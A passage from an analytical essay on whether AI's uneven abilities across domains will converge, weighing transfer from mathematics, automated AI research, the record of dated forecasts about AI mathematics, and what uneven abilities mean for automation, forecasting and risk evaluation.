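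Freelance projects are much harder to score automatically than mathematical answers. If the lag on such work were generally 11 months, Hilton's estimate of two to five years would be too long. But the match could be a coincidence. The two percentages measure different things, and both may start near zero only because benchmark makers tend to publish when the best models score close to zero. Freelance projects also come with written instructions and a definite end, unlike running a business.

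### Rising together without closing gaps

Another argument for convergence is that benchmark scores share a strong common factor, meaning that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This is a good reason to expect AI's weak abilities to pass human level eventually, but abilities can rise together without getting any closer to each other.

Percentages can hide this. Suppose scores follow the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used, and one benchmark is three units harder for AI than another. The table shows how the two scores change as a model's capability rises.

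| Capability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 2% | 25 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 18% | 64 |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 25 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 98% | 2 |

The gap first grows and then almost vanishes, though the difference in difficulty stays at three units. In the last row, the model still fails about 20 times as often on the harder benchmark. The gap has therefore closed for users who can tolerate a 2% failure rate, but it is as wide as ever for those who need near-perfect reliability.

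### Whether ability in mathematics carries over

Gaps between domains would shrink faster if training in mathematics improved other abilities, and some people at OpenAI seem to be counting on this. zhbchao's summary of an OpenAI discussion with the mathematician Ernest Ryu describes mathematics as a training ground for systems that can work independently for longer, with an automated researcher as the long-term goal. Web Directions' *AI and the future of math*, an introduction to an interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, presents mathematics as a concrete preview of AI progress in other fields.

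Hilton is less hopeful and expects that, as models move beyond human ability and into specialist areas, progress will depend more on intuitions that are useful only in those areas. Highly specialised mathematical skill doesn't seem to help people much with other work, and skills generally transfer less well in machine learning than in people.

The best experimental evidence from 2026 comes from small models. In tests by Yin and colleagues, training on checked mathematics improved coding about as much as training on chat did, but improved conversation only 45% as much. Logic and puzzles also needed direct practice, so training on mathematics helped other abilities but did not replace the need to train them directly.

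Another commenter on Hilton's post argued that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer, because of a known correspondence between proofs and programs. A proof that a suitable object exists can also serve as a program for producing one. The argument is unconvincing because programmers don't always start from an exact specification. Much of their work is finding out what the program should do, which a proof can't settle.

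Leading models have also differed in which of the two abilities is stronger, with GPT-6 Astra better at mathematics than software and Claude models better at software. Epoch AI reported in May that Claude's gap might be narrowing, because Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general level in mathematics, while earlier versions had fallen further short. Transfer from coding or more training in mathematics could explain the change, but outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the models were trained on.

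None of this settles the question that Cotra and Narayanan agreed would matter most in 2025. Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can advance, because a system has to learn from mistakes in real organisations, where data comes slowly and errors have serious consequences. Narayanan said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against this view. The small-model experiments tested neither possibility.

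### AI that works on its own weaknesses

The most ambitious argument for convergence is that AI will take over AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner calls this a typical "anti-jagged" view and accepts that it might be right. Hilton's forecast deliberately excludes this possibility, and one commenter replied that the exclusion might explain much of the forecast's result. The commenter guessed that fully automating research engineering alone could make AI progress about three times faster.

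At that speed, a lag of five years would shrink to 20 months if research were the only cause of delay. But if two of the five years were spent waiting for results from real businesses, only the other three would shrink, to one, and the lag would still be three years. AI research can also target a weakness only if somebody can measure it, which is hardest for the tasks that Toner expects to lag. Automated research therefore seems likely to close some gaps quickly but leave those that depend on slow feedback.

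Even so, a system that could learn from much less data would need less of that feedback. Cotra worries that AI companies might build such a system almost entirely through simulations and internal use, before it had done much work elsewhere. The gaps that are slowest to close could then disappear with little warning.

### Litt's view of unevenness within mathematics

The January 2026 podcast with Daniel Litt is titled *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, but Litt's own claims are more qualified. Litt says that "if models continue in the current paradigm where they're very jagged", they could still be very valuable.

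Litt gave reasons why one system might not become good at every area of mathematics. Mathematicians are good at very different things, while the few leading models tend to solve the same problems, so they add less variety than the same number of people would. Litt thought models made real attempts at combinatorics and were strong at inequalities, where writing code helps. In algebraic geometry, he thought they mostly looked for something similar in the literature and added a step or two.

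The deeper worry was about new ideas. When mathematicians invent a new kind of object, others "make friends with it" by playing with examples until they develop an intuition. Litt thought a model could read the definition but would need retraining to develop that intuition. First Proof gives a little evidence against the strongest form of this claim, because all four systems passed the problem about an object with a half-page definition. But that problem required one short proof, while Litt meant getting to know a subject over months.

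Litt had also called number theory a weak area, but AI soon produced two of its most famous results there, in October and November, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This suggests that weaknesses in particular fields can disappear quickly, but without success rates for each field, we can't tell whether AI's ability has become more even across mathematics.

Litt also said that the same limitation held AI back in mathematical research as in other work: it couldn't do tasks that take people months. Litt expected high-quality mathematical research at about the time that AI could do six-month software projects, and thought it very unlikely that mathematics needed an extra ingredient. According to Todd, in April 2026 AI could complete software tasks with 80% reliability only if they took a person no more than about three hours, and about six hours seemed likely by the end of the year.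 But AI proved the Riemann hypothesis long before it could reliably do six-month projects, which fits better with Hilton's view that mathematics would come first because proofs are easy to check.

Other kinds of mathematical work are catching up more slowly. In August, Schneier on Security still described AI as weak at building deep and sustained new theory. Pixton wrote the same month that 2026 was the year using LLMs became a small net benefit to Pixton's own understanding. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

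### How the dated predictions fared

| Prediction | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (median of over 1,000): AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
| L Rudolf L, February 2025: AI solves a Millennium problem in 2025–26, with little immediate effect outside mathematics | Right about the date, though L Rudolf L named Google DeepMind and OpenAI did it |
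| Todd, after August 2025: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: a 7% chance that AI solves such a problem by December 2027 | It did so in September 2026 |
| Litt, January 2026: many mildly interesting conjectures fall to AI within a year | Right, and so did many important ones |
| Litt, January 2026: AI solves no Millennium problem autonomously within ten years | Wrong, unless Buckmaster's disputed account of the Navier–Stokes proof means that it was not autonomous |
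| Litt, January 2026: about a 15% chance that someone proves the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | Alpöge and Claude proved it in under ten months |
| Gowers, August 2026: the abilities of LLMs will continue to change rapidly | Right |

(The researchers' survey and Todd's forecasts come from Todd's review. A commenter on Hilton's post quotes the prediction by L Rudolf L, a pseudonymous writer.)

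If we spread Litt's 15% evenly over the ten years, the chance of a proof in the first ten months was only about 1.3%, though one surprising event doesn't refute the forecast. Litt had said that AI had barely changed his estimate, because solving contest problems seemed so far from what a major conjecture would need. Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt* reports his similar view that patient search with existing ideas might resolve some long-standing conjectures, but that the Riemann hypothesis needed new ideas of a kind that models had shown no sign of producing. His view of patient search has held up very well. He was wrong about what AI could do on the Riemann hypothesis, though experts may take years to decide how new the ideas in the proof are.

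In March 2025, Litt bet at 3:1 that AI would not, by 2030, autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost similar to that of human experts. In the podcast, Litt put the chance of losing at 25% or a little higher. In February, soon after the episode came out, Litt expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). The bet is a better test of lasting unevenness than the Millennium problems because it requires AI to produce such papers repeatedly, so one famous result would not be enough.

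Gowers's expectation is harder to get wrong because it gives no date or amount. But Gowers also offered a test in August, which was that if LLMs were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed should have produced far more results. OpenAI released 372 results two months later. The earlier shortage had been evidence of some weakness, but the release doesn't prove that no weakness remained, and the same model made no progress on about nine in ten of its problems. Gowers (2026) admits in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that even his group in Cambridge, which had been trying to build theorem provers that imitate human mathematicians, was surprised by how fast LLMs overtook that approach.

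The large errors in Todd's forecasts were in domains with checkable answers. AI was more than a year ahead of the forecasts on FrontierMath and on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming. It reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, while Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026. Todd was about right on the length of software tasks AI could complete, and in expecting that AI would not yet have large effects on employment. Within mathematics, the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights closed faster than Todd expected, but the gap between mathematics and the wider economy stayed open.

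### What follows for automation

Suppose a job consists of five tasks, and AI has a 50% chance of being good enough at each. If its abilities are perfectly even, it can do either all five or none, so the chance that it can do the whole job is 50%. If its abilities at the five tasks are independent, that chance is about 3%. Unevenness can therefore greatly delay full automation even when average ability is the same.

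If the gaps between domains last, people and AI will probably keep working together. Narayanan thinks most jobs will quickly shift towards the tasks AI can't yet do. Toner expects organisations that can reorganise around AI's strengths to have an advantage, especially new ones without old procedures to change. Mathematics would be an extreme example of such a strength. One commenter on Hilton's post suggested that if stating a problem formally became almost the same as solving it, companies might restate engineering problems as mathematics and test dozens of designs a day without building them.

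If the gaps close, companies could use AI as a "drop-in remote worker" that needs no special procedures, and they would gain less from reorganising early. Toner doubts that this will happen before uneven AI has transformed much of the economy. If AI passes human level at everything while staying uneven, ability will no longer be a reason to employ people for any task. The delays that Mollick describes in trials and approvals would remain, as would any work that people prefer other people to do.

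### What follows for forecasting

Whether or not the gaps in ability close, forecasters can reduce some errors by extrapolating benchmark scores in log-odds. Todd points out that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. On FrontierMath, the best score rose by about three percentage points a month between November 2024 and the end of 2025. Continuing that line for nine months gives 67% in September 2026, while continuing the trend in log-odds gives 89%, much closer to the actual 94%.

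If all of AI's abilities keep rising together, a forecaster can use one general index and add a delay for each domain. But if the delays change, as they would when a company suddenly fixes a reverse salient, each domain needs its own forecast. Mollick advises watching the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks, but this is getting harder to do cheaply. Epoch AI argued in May that new tests must give up at least one of four conveniences: using only text, keeping tasks short, grading answers easily, and relying on human experts to be better than AI. The remaining weaknesses may be in the kinds of work that are most expensive to test.

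### What follows for judging risk

In the example with five tasks, unevenness made it less likely that AI could do all of them but more likely that it could do at least one. The chance that it can do at least one is 50% if its abilities are even and 97% if they are independent. A job may need all five tasks, but if any one of them would be enough to cause serious harm, uneven AI is more dangerous than even AI.

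Cotra distinguishes between what must be true of every case and what must be true of at least one. The date when AI has replaced every job depends on the slowest industries, while the date of the first disaster depends on whichever harmful use comes first, and criminals won't wait for regulators' approval. Narayanan replies that many dangerous projects also have several steps, and that a lack of advice, which an AI could supply, may not be what holds people back. To prevent biological weapons, Narayanan would rather control the materials.

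The significance of a single impressive result therefore depends on how AI abilities are connected. If training in mathematics improves AI broadly, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an early sign of what AI will soon do elsewhere. If it doesn't, we can infer little from the proof about whether AI could run a company without help. In both cases, a single poor result is weak reassurance. A model that misreads a clock may still be excellent at finding flaws in software, and the weakness may be gone within a year.

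Unevenness also affects how much warning we would get of dangerous abilities. Cotra imagines a trial of whether AI can talk high-school students through making smallpox, and asks what to do if the first such trial succeeds. Narayanan hopes that regular testing would show the danger approaching gradually. But suppose a task has six steps, and AI does five of them with 99% reliability and always fails at the sixth. AI scores zero on the whole task, however good it becomes at the other five steps. If a developer then raises its reliability on the sixth step to 99%, the score jumps to 94%. Testing each step separately would have shown in advance that AI was failing only at the sixth.

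Toner also argues for working now on AI's defensive abilities, such as those useful against cyberattacks or pandemics. This work could wait for better models if AI were going to become good at everything at once. If AI stays uneven, nothing ensures that defensive abilities will arrive before dangerous ones.
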